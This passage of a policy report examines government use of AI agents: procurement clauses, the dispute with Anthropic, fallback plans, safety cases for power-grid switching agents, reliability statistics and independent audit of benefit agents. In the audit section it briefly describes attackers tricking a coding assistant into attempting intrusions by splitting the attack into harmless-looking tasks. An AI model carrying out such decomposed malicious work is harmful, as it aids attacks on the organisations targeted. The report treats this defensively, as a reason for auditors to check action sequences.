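| Tools for government tests | The contractor must provide them | The contractor must provide them | Best efforts |
| Suspending the AI | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
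| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs | The contractor pays | The contractor pays, up to 25% of the order |

Most of the changes favoured contractors, but the government gained a wider right to suspend the AI. GSA also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" that an executive order requires agencies to seek in the models they buy. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political pressure than the drafts had, but that an official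 could still use it to coerce a supplier.

### The US government's break with Anthropic

Political pressure on a supplier had already threatened agencies' access to its models. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use of its Claude models. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March while Anthropic challenged it in court.

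GSA published its first draft of the procurement clause soon after what Burr & Forman called a "very public breakup". The draft gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and said that a system must not refuse to produce results because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Together, these terms would have prevented suppliers from imposing the kind of restrictions that had caused the dispute.

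Users outside government agencies also lost access that year. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In October, the government reached a purchasing agreement with Anthropic, which it had tried to exclude eight months earlier.

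One can defend either the government's position or Anthropic's, since a defence ministry has reason to worry if a private company can limit its operations, and a company has reason to refuse uses it considers dangerous. But an office that processed disability claims could have lost its agent because of a dispute it had no part in, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

Paragraph (i) would have been little help in either episode. It requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to provide an overlap between models, but it does not bind a president or an export authority. If the government orders a contractor to withdraw a model, the contractor cannot offer 30 more days of access.

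The two episodes also call for different preparations. In June, an agency could have moved to one of Anthropic's older models if it had already tested one. After the February order, it would have needed another company's model. For a ministry outside the United States, a second American supplier protects against the failure of one company, but might not protect against US export controls, since the same controls may apply to both suppliers.

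### What to save before the contract ends

Evidence can be lost even when a supplier leaves as planned. When a contract ends, the final clause requires the supplier to delete government data and anything it built from that data, which Zava quotes as "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Fine-tuned weights are the numbers inside a model after extra training for one customer. Embeddings and indexes are files an agent uses to search documents. If the benefit agent missed a medical report because of a faulty index, investigators would need that index to find out why.

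Deleting everything on the last day of the contract protects claimants' privacy, but it could also remove evidence that the supplier caused errors which claimants have yet to discover.

Contractors had their own reasons to oppose complete deletion. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that backup systems keep copies on fixed cycles and a court may order a company to preserve data for a lawsuit. It proposed letting contractors keep such data if they told the contracting officer and gave the legal basis. The Business Software Alliance asked for exemptions for security logs and audit records. These proposals would protect some evidence but largely let the supplier choose what to preserve.

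The clause lets the agency direct otherwise in writing, so the agency should do so before the contract ends. For the benefits ministry, a workable order would be to

1. list everything the supplier holds, including logs, prompts, indexes and fine-tuned weights
2. copy what the ministry needs as evidence into its own archive
3. open the copies in another system and reconstruct a few old decisions from them
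4. tell the supplier in writing which remaining material to hold, for how long and why
5. order the deletion of the rest and check the written record of it.

The third step is easy to skip. The March draft required exported data to be complete enough for a separate system to reconstruct it, and to be in a common format such as JSON or XML. The June draft also required open or standard formats and enough explanatory information to use the data elsewhere. Suppliers objected that this might force them to reveal how their products worked. The Business Software Alliance added that customers of online software may not be able to export everything in a form that runs seamlessly on a competitor's service. The ministry should therefore try an export in the first year of the contract, while it can still withhold payment or change its plans.

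The ministry may be unable to obtain fine-tuned weights, and they are often useless without the underlying model, which belongs to the supplier. The ministry could ask the supplier to keep the weights available for a fixed period, or have an independent third party hold them, but somebody would still need to be able to run the model. For most appeals, the logs and source documents will be more useful than the weights.

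### Fallback suppliers and open-weight models

Even with a second supplier under contract, the ministry cannot switch until the new agent has a prompt that suits its model, connections to the same records and permissions of its own. If officials start this work only when the first supplier fails, they will have to rush the tests or stop the service. Zava recommends a "warm fallback", one that is ready to take over. The ministry could send the second agent copies of 50 claims a day, without letting it enter any decisions, and compare its results with the first agent's. That would add only 2.5% to the number of claims processed, though the ministry would also have to pay for the connections and security checks.

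A second supplier that runs its service on the first supplier's model offers less protection than it seems to. The ministry should ask every bidder to name the model companies and data centres it depends on, and require notice if these change.

Open-weight models offer another way to reduce dependence. Their developers publish the weights, so the ministry can download a copy and run it on its own computers. The developer cannot retire that copy, though it can stop releasing updates. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the protection of such models. They argued that open models help users avoid dependence on a single provider and keep the knowledge they build up (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of any kind of AI, but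 this part of their argument is sound.

An open-weight copy would also help with old cases. If the ministry had used such a model to decide the claim in the second year and had archived the model, investigators in the ninth year could still change the walking distance and run the case again. The ministry would have to keep the surrounding software and the model's settings too, and make sure suitable hardware was still available.

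In exchange, the ministry takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. It must buy or rent powerful computers, correct security faults and employ people who can run the model. Its copy will also fall behind newer models unless the ministry replaces it, and the new model will need the same tests as any other replacement.

American agencies must also consider where the model came from. The final procurement clause does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover models that publish only their weights, so an open-weight model chosen as a fallback could be harder to buy through a contractor than the agency expected.

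### Keeping the ability to work by hand

None of these fallbacks will work if the fault lies in something they share, such as the ministry's own records system, or if a court orders the ministry to stop using agents for refusals. Officials would then have to decide claims themselves, which is possible only if the ministry still employs people who know how.

Suppose the ministry had used one of the two withdrawn models in June 2026 and had no other agent. The model was unavailable for 12 full working days, during which 24,000 claims would have arrived, or 2,000 a day. If an official needs an hour to decide a claim, 60 trained officials working seven hours a day could decide 420 claims daily. The other 1,580 would wait, and the backlog would reach about 19,000. If the agent could process 2,500 claims a day after it returned, the ministry would need another 38 working days to clear the backlog,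 so the delays would last about ten weeks in all.

The ministry would have to keep 286 officials to replace the agent completely, which would remove much of the reason for having it. It can instead decide in advance which work comes first. Existing payments would continue without review, officials would handle new claims from people with no other income, and claims for small increases would wait. The law might have to allow provisional payments to people whose claims the ministry could not decide in time.

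The officials who review refusals are the obvious people to do this work, if they regularly decide some claims from the original documents. The ministry could test the plan once a year by switching the agent off for a day. Staff might discover that the payment system no longer accepts manual entries, or that nobody remembers how to request a hospital report.

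## Agents in power grids, air traffic and other critical services

Electricity, air traffic control and water supply are mission-critical services, meaning that their failure endangers life, safety or basic functions of society. An agent that switches on a power line while engineers are repairing it can kill them instantly, and no appeal can correct that. By contrast, if the ministry's agent wrongly refuses a disability claim, a tribunal can order payment of the arrears even nine years later.

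Errors in these services can also spread faster than people notice them. In August 2003 a software fault stopped the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. For more than an hour the operators did not realise that their grid was in trouble, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

People in a control room need to know in advance who may act, whose instruction takes priority and who can stop the machine, whereas after a benefits error there is usually time to work out who should correct it. In July 2002 two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance equipment on one of them instructed the crew to climb, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, but the other crew followed its own equipment and also descended. The aircraft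 collided and 71 people died. The rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. They now require pilots to follow the equipment unless doing so would be dangerous. The equipment was not AI, but using an AI agent in a control room raises the same question.

### Advisory and controlling uses

An AI system in live use can be limited to giving advice. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched an AI system that helps air traffic controllers with flight routes. Controllers make the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) identifies the supplier as Air Space Intelligence.

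Don Beyer, a member of Congress from Virginia, had doubts about using a new AI air traffic control tool at airports around Washington, but a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of them, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). In mid-September the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had promised that AI would enter US airspace gradually and under human oversight, as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). By 11 November the FAA was using its AI system nationwide to cut delays and shorten some flights, according to Broderick's *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026).

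Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), security agencies from seven countries list established and potential uses of AI in these systems. The uses closest to the equipment are mainly predictive models that detect early signs of a fault or forecast when a machine will need maintenance. Some modern controllers also run small models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Language models and agents typically belong in the business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant. An agent that operated switches itself would go well beyond these uses.

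### What a safety case contains

Before such an agent goes live, its operator can justify running it with a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claims in a safety case have to be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. Safety claims are also rarely certain, so engineers should state how confident they are in them, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

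Suppose a regional power company wants an agent to plan switching. Before a crew can repair a line, staff must check that other lines can carry the load, open the switches at both ends and connect the dead line to earth. Afterwards they reverse these steps. The agent might recommend the sequence at first and operate the switches later.

| Part of the safety case | Agent that recommends switching | Agent that performs switching |
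|---|---|---|
| Claim | A dangerous command reaches the grid less than once in 100,000 hours | The same |
| Stated use | Planned maintenance on one regional network | Planned maintenance on listed switches, with no other fault on the network |
| Main dangers | An engineer approves a wrong sequence | The agent energises a line under repair, overloads another line or stops halfway |
| Central argument | The engineer checks each sequence independently | A separate safety layer blocks dangerous commands |
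| Main evidence | The share of planted errors that engineers catch | Tests of the safety layer, simulation and parallel running |
| If the agent fails | Engineers write the sequence themselves | The switches stay as they are, and engineers take over |
| Who accepts the risk | The head of the control room | A senior engineer with the power to disconnect the agent |
| What ends the approval | A new model, a changed network or a fall in the share of errors caught | A new model, a changed network or an unexplained dangerous command |

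The case for an agent that only recommends depends on the engineer catching its errors, and reviewers often miss errors when a machine is usually right. According to a conference paper from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), a tool may not need formal qualification if staff fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such a check. By that standard, a company could not treat its agent as a mere adviser if its engineers approved sequences after a quick glance.

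A safety case can also be badly done. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The power company should therefore ask somebody outside the project to look for ways the agent could cause harm.

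### How much failure-free running can prove

The table's claim of less than one dangerous command in 100,000 hours is modest for equipment that can kill people, but it is still very hard to prove by running the agent and counting the dangerous commands.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has had no failures, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

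e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), supporting a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of failure-free testing at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. One system running day and night would need about 34 years to reach 300,000 hours.

One agent would take about 34 years to collect 300,000 hours of operation, and suppliers retire models long before that. A model that lasts 14 months can run for about 10,200 hours. If it never fails in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3 failures in 10,000 hours, or one every 20 weeks. If its record does not count for the next model, the company has to start again with each replacement. Even after 34 years without a failure, it could not rule out that its current agent would fail every 20 weeks. Running more copies helps,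 but 30 identical agents would still take about 14 months to collect 300,000 hours, by which time the supplier would be retiring the model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They assume that engineers know nothing about a program's reliability except that it has run for n hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then n/(n + t), so it has a 50% chance of running for another n hours. To have a 95% chance of running for the next 14 months without failing, it would first have to run without failing for 19 times as long, or about 22 years.

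Engineers usually have other information about a program, such as how it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this evidence but show that it is weak. If a development method has produced eight safe systems out of eight, the same kind of calculation gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be safe. Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent errors appear early and the rarer ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

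The targets for aircraft are far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

General Electric, which made FirstEnergy's alarm software, said after the blackout that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. That record would support an upper bound of one failure per million hours. At that rate, a failure could still occur almost every year across a hundred control rooms, which together run for a million hours in about 14 months.

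The 3/n rule also depends on conditions that an agent may not meet. According to Ladkin, future inputs must follow the same pattern as those in the test, and somebody must have noticed every failure. In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer. The usual calculation also assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on what happened earlier, which is doubtful for an agent that saves notes from one job to the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers cautious bounds that do not require independent tests, though these are also unreliable if failures went unnoticed.

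### Parallel running, simulation and old evidence

In parallel running, the new agent receives live data and proposes actions while the existing system or the engineers stay in control. The company can collect hours of experience this way without risk to the grid. The 30-day overlap between models that American contractors must try to provide would give 720 hours, enough to set an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 240 hours. But an ordinary month contains few emergencies, and because nobody carries out the agent's proposals, the company does not learn how the agent would respond to the results of its own actions.

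Simulation is faster when the work consists of separate jobs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a reliability target that would take more than a million years to test for a system with ten inputs a second would take about 16 months for a system with one input a day. Planned switching also has infrequent inputs. If a simulator needed a minute per job, it could run 30,000 jobs in about three weeks. If none produced a dangerous result, that would support an upper bound of one dangerous result per 10,000 jobs.

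The simulated jobs have to resemble the real ones, and someone or something has to judge whether each result was safe. A simulator will not include a mislabelled switch or a flooded substation unless its designers thought of it. The company can improve the simulator by adding every unusual event from its own history and keeping some of them secret from the agent's supplier.

It would help if a new model could inherit some of its predecessor's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how far this is justified. Let p be the old system's known probability of failing when it has to act, and c the engineers' confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the most cautious estimate of its probability of failure is

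1 − c(1 − p)

If the old system fails once in 10,000 times and the engineers are 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's estimated chance of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 10%. The estimate is this high because the new system, if it is worse, might fail every time for all the engineers know. A few successful tests make that very unlikely, but they do not bring the estimate back down to one in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting from the old system's estimated reliability and adding the new system's test results, because this gives too optimistic an answer even if the new system is certain to be better.

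Claims that a system is "proven in use", or at least equivalent to an earlier one, arise in many kinds of licensing, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). A supplier will probably make such a claim for a new model that scores higher on general tests, but the power company needs evidence from its own switching jobs to support it.

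### A simple safety layer

The company can avoid much of this difficulty by placing a small, separate program between the agent and the switches to check every command against fixed rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent. The program might block commands that would energise a line while a repair permit is open, load a line beyond its limit, or operate more than a set number of switches in an hour. It should run on its own hardware and take its own measurements, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

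Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems because engineers can analyse such subsystems more easily. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler also advise keeping the number of interacting parts low. The rules for one switch may fit on a page, which makes them easier to analyse than a language model with billions of adjustable numbers.

The nuclear industry has long designed plants so that their safety does not depend on near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software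 Reliability*. By Ladkin's figures, testers can demonstrate that level with 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%.

Suppose the agent issues a dangerous command every 3,400 hours, the highest rate consistent with 14 months without failure. If the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of these commands, one will reach the grid every 3.4 million hours, or about 390 years. That is 34 times better than the target of one in 100,000 hours. The company can also keep the same layer when it replaces the model, so the evidence for the layer keeps growing.

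This calculation is valid only if the safety layer is no more likely to fail on commands the agent gets wrong than on other commands. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, even programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the agent and the safety layer used the same outdated map of the network, both could treat a live line as dead. A voltage sensor on the line would give the layer independent information.

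A safety layer cannot block dangers that its designers did not list, and it cannot make an agent act when action is needed. It may also block so many harmless commands that staff find a way to bypass it. The company needs conventional automation or trained engineers to act when the agent does not, and it must retest the rules whenever the network changes.

### Who has final authority

In their guidance, CISA and its partner agencies hold people ultimately responsible for the physical safety of operational technology. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A company that let a language-model agent operate switches would therefore need to leave safety decisions to something else, such as a rule-based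 safety layer.

The agencies also recommend testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in live operation. They advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to make sure staff keep the skills to run it by hand. Where possible, operators should push data from the plant to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access. These recommendations are voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure and that existing technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems.

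In European aviation, the answer depends on how much the AI does. EASA distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Supports people in gathering information or deciding | Decides |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Little or no intervention at the time |

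An agent that recommended switching would be at level 1 on this scale, and one that performed it would be at level 2 or 3. EASA regards having a person in the loop as sufficient only if that person has a realistic task, training, alerts and a way to override the system. For level 3, the agency lists who remains responsible as a question that regulators should ask applicants, so the sector has not settled this.

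The European rules are still developing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released guidance for comment that covers level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to its 2023 plan for AI, EASA has applied earlier guidance to particular certification projects through special conditions. Pilots want stricter limits, which would exclude most language models. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that their European association considers a system unsuitable if nobody can follow its inputs, processing and decisions.

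In North America, mandatory reliability standards for electricity require companies to staff their real-time control positions with certified system operators. A transmission operator must act, or instruct others to act, to keep the grid reliable. A certified person therefore has final authority over switching, even when software proposes it. American nuclear regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, although a 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its rules wholesale. In both industries, protective equipment may still disconnect a line or shut down a reactor without human approval, so engineers exercise their authority beforehand, when they choose the settings.

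The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Aviation is not on this list because the Act covers it mainly through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

A switching agent is not obviously a "safety component". The Act's introductory text describes these as components that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A supplier could argue that switching is part of ordinary operation. However, the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, as an agent would if it energised the wrong line. The supplier of an agent that only recommends switching might instead rely on an exemption for AI that carries out narrow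 or preparatory tasks. The company should settle the classification before it buys, because it determines whether the Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply. Those rules take effect in December 2027 for this category, as they do for benefits.

The public gets less information about AI systems used in infrastructure than about those used in benefits. Under the Act, public bodies do not have to assess a critical-infrastructure system's effects on fundamental rights, people affected by its decisions have no right to an explanation, and providers register these systems only at national level. Some of this secrecy has security reasons, but the secrecy makes the company's own safety case more important.

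### Where people are too slow

Operators have a strong argument for automation, because some events leave no time for a person to decide. On 28 April 2025 the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first major loss of generation, too quickly for an engineer to read, check and approve a recommendation.

Protective relays on power grids already disconnect faulty lines in about a tenth of a second, and an agent that runs on a large language model would usually need longer than that to choose its first step. The need for a fast response therefore does not by itself justify using an agent. Agents are better suited to the minutes after a fault, when somebody has to find a safe way to restore supply, though simpler programs already do some of this work. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that conventional automated switching had reduced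 the number of customers affected by a fault by up to 45%.

An agent may still be worth having for faults that simpler programs cannot handle. Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths, for instance if someone at home depends on an electric ventilator. The fair comparison is with engineers, who also make mistakes. If they made one dangerous switching error in 20,000 hours, the agent would have to run for 60,000 hours without a failure to support the claim that it was at least as safe. Six identical agents could together complete those hours in about 14 months.

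An agent can act quickly under human authority if people approve its actions in advance. The engineer on duty could approve a list of restoration routes each morning, after checking them against the day's repairs. If a line failed, the agent could use any route on the list that the safety layer allowed, and would have to ask about anything else. The engineer on duty would be responsible for the list, and the senior engineer who accepted the safety case would be responsible for letting the agent use it.

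## Independent audit of government agents

The engineers who accept a switching agent's safety case and the officials who own a benefit agent work for the organisations that run those agents. They may be careful and honest, but they are judging systems they chose themselves. In an audit, a body independent of them examines the evidence. Without both independence and access to the evidence, that body can do little more than repeat the organisation's own account.

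### Who checks the ministry

Four kinds of checker could examine the benefit agent.

| Checker | Who appoints it | What it can demand | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The head of the ministry | Whatever the ministry's own rules allow | Managers and the ministry's audit committee |
| An assessor hired by the supplier | The supplier | Whatever its contract with the supplier allows | The supplier and its customers |
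| A US inspector general | The president or the agency head | The agency's records, and documents from outsiders by subpoena | The agency head and Congress |
| A national audit office | Usually parliament or the head of state, for a fixed term | Records that a statute entitles it to see | Parliament and the public |

A presentation published by PEMPAL (2023), a network of public finance officials, explains what makes an audit office independent, citing international declarations of 1977 and 2007. The bodies under audit must have no influence over the office's structure or its staff's careers, the office must be free to choose what to audit, and parliament must directly approve enough money for the work.

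An assessor hired by the supplier has none of this protection. Its certificate can save the ministry from inspecting a data centre, but it usually covers the supplier's general procedures, not the ministry's disability claims. Lucy Poole, a deputy head of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, similarly told the chairs of government audit committees in July that agencies can buy capability from companies but "we cannot buy our way out of public responsibility" (Poole, 2026).

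Internal auditors know the service well and can return every month. Poole wants audit committees to see plans for AI while managers are still forming them, and described a committee that only turns up at the end as absent. But a committee that helped design the agent would later be checking its own advice. It can avoid this by asking for evidence early and leaving the design choices to managers.

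American inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. Their weak point is job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved favorable opinion. A regulator's audit would get 0 if the auditor used the same AI system as the agent and relied on the agent's own account, whatever the regulator's legal powers. Ghanem and Al-Bander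 concede that a 2 in one respect may not equal a 2 in another, so the grades are better for finding an audit's weakest point than for ranking audits.

### What auditors can expect to find

An auditor depends on records that the ministry created years earlier. *Enable AI auditing*, part of the Australian government's AI technical standard, requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes over an AI system's life. Suggested measures include tracing decisions from the original requirements to their effects in operation, and recording the system's version and who changed it, under what authority and why. Agencies should also avoid conflicts of interest in their audits.

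With these measures, an auditor could answer many questions about the refused claim, but the standard makes them optional, introducing them with "this may include". One of the options is to disable the capture of inputs and outputs, which may protect privacy but would leave an auditor unable to reconstruct the refusal.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each it gives practices for agencies, questions to ask them and procedures for auditors. GAO wrote it before today's AI agents existed, so an auditor would have to add tests of permissions, tool calls and sub-agents.

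GAO's later reviews showed that the AI inventories auditors start from can be unreliable. In December 2023 it reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI uses. In February 2024 it reported that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory was not AI. GAO also published a short explainer on AI agents in September 2025, but it was not an audit.

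The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Guide to the Audit of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration* (2026) groups thirteen areas of risk under trustworthiness, cost-effectiveness and skills, and shows which matter during planning, development and operation. Including cost-effectiveness is useful because an accurate agent can still cost more than it saves. The guide has no retirement phase, although a ministry is most likely to lose evidence when it retires an agent.

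### An audit of the benefit agent

Suppose the national audit office begins an audit at the start of the third year, a few weeks after the ministry wrongly refused the disability claim. The ministry's second model made that mistake and will stay in service until the end of the year.

The auditors start with the legal provision that allows the agent to enter refusals. They compare its date with the day an engineer gave the agent that ability, since any refusals entered before the provision would lack authority. They also ask the responsible official to stop the agent while they watch, to check that the official controls it and does not have to telephone the supplier first.

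Next, the auditors test the permissions. The register may state that the agent cannot open closed claims or enter payments, so they try both with a test copy that has the same permissions. They also read the log for sequences of actions, because a series of permitted steps can still cause harm. Poole gave the example of a state-sponsored group that tricked an Anthropic coding tool into trying to break into about thirty organisations in 2025. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless, so the log of any single task could look normal.

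The auditors should then draw a sample of decisions from the payment system rather than the agent's log. If the payment system has 500,000 decisions for the year and the log has 498,500, the agent's software failed to log 1,500 cases, and a sample drawn from the log could not include them.

The ministry refuses 600 claims a day, or 150,000 a year. The auditors choose 400 of these at random. For each one, an auditor who knows disability law decides the claim from the original documents before looking at the agent's result, then follows the agent's steps to find where they differ from the auditor's own. At two hours a case, this would take six auditors about a month.

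If 12 of the 400 refusals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between 1.7% and 5.2% (a 95% interval), so about 2,600 to 7,800 people were probably wrongly refused that year. Lost records would add to the uncertainty. If the auditors could reconstruct only 380 of the cases and 12 of those were wrong, the error rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 20 refusals were all correct, to 8%, if they were all wrong. The report should give that range, because leaving out the 20 cases would reward the ministry for losing its records.

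Records can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its readings of them might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A digital signature on such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. Similarly, the ministry's software might save only the first ten pages of every medical report and miss a walking distance given on page 12. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the capture was complete, which cases it came from and what it left out.

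While the second model is still running, the auditors can put the refused claim through it another 20 times, using a copy of the agent that cannot enter decisions. If it reads 20 metres as 200 every time, something about the report probably causes the error, and the auditors can look for other reports in the same format. If it makes the mistake only once, the error is largely random, and similar mistakes may be scattered across all the claims. The American procurement clause lets the government run its own tests of a supplier's system, and a ministry should make sure its contracts extend this right to auditors.

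The auditors check changes against approvals in both directions. They pick changes from the software's history and look for the approval of each, which can uncover changes nobody authorised. They also pick approvals and check what the engineers did, in case somebody approved a small edit to the instructions and the engineers made a larger one.

A named person should sign the audit report. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI gather evidence and suggest what to examine, but the audit opinion has to come from a human with the authority to withhold it.

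Audit offices can usually recommend changes but not order them, so somebody has to follow up. In April 2026 GAO made six recommendations to a bureau of the US Treasury about protecting data in its payment systems. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others. By September it had implemented none of them. Such a delay would matter even more for an agent, because the ministry might replace the model in the meantime and declare the problem solved. The auditors should word their recommendations to apply to the service, for instance by calling for every future model to pass a test on medical reports with walking distances.

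### After the supplier retires the model

An audit in the ninth year could still establish a good deal.

| Question | While the old model runs | After it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have authority to refuse the claim? | Compare the statute with the register | The same |
| Was the refusal correct? | Decide the claim again from the documents | The same, if the documents survive |
| How many other refusals were wrong? | Check a sample, and rerun suspicious cases | Check a sample |
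| Did the walking distance cause the refusal? | Change the distance and run the claim again | Infer it from the log and any tests on file |
| How often would the agent misread this report? | Run the claim many times | Look for the same error in similar cases |

The auditors can do most of what the claimant needs without the model, but they lose the ability to experiment.

An audit office could not fully audit every agent before each replacement. It could, however, have the ministry give notice whenever a model is about to be retired, then select a few hundred old cases for the ministry to run through the model several times while it is still available. The audit office would keep the results. The ministry could not prepare for the cases because it would not know in advance which ones the auditors would choose.

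### Early audits in Australia

Audits of AI have so far tended to examine how agencies manage it. For example, the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined whether the tax office had effective arrangements for governing AI, designing and deploying its models, and monitoring them. The auditors rated all three "partly effective". In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built. By August it had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its models, and the auditors found no evidence of structured and regular monitoring. The tax office agreed to all seven of their recommendations.

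Poole thinks the tax office was ahead of most agencies because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. In Poole's view, the lesson is that an agency can have a framework without having evidence that it works. But an audit of this kind would not have found the misread medical report. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would keep concentrating on governance while it built the skills to test more deeply how AI tools operate. It will need those skills across a large part of government. *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026) reports that in 2023–24, 56 public bodies told the audit office that they had adopted AI, up from 36 a year earlier.

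Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit published *Proceed with caution*, its report on the *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, in 2025. The committee warned that AI would soon outpace the government's ability to govern it unless the government immediately put effective and co-ordinated frameworks in place. The tax office audit suggests that frameworks alone will not be enough, since that agency had an AI strategy but no way to measure whether the strategy was working.

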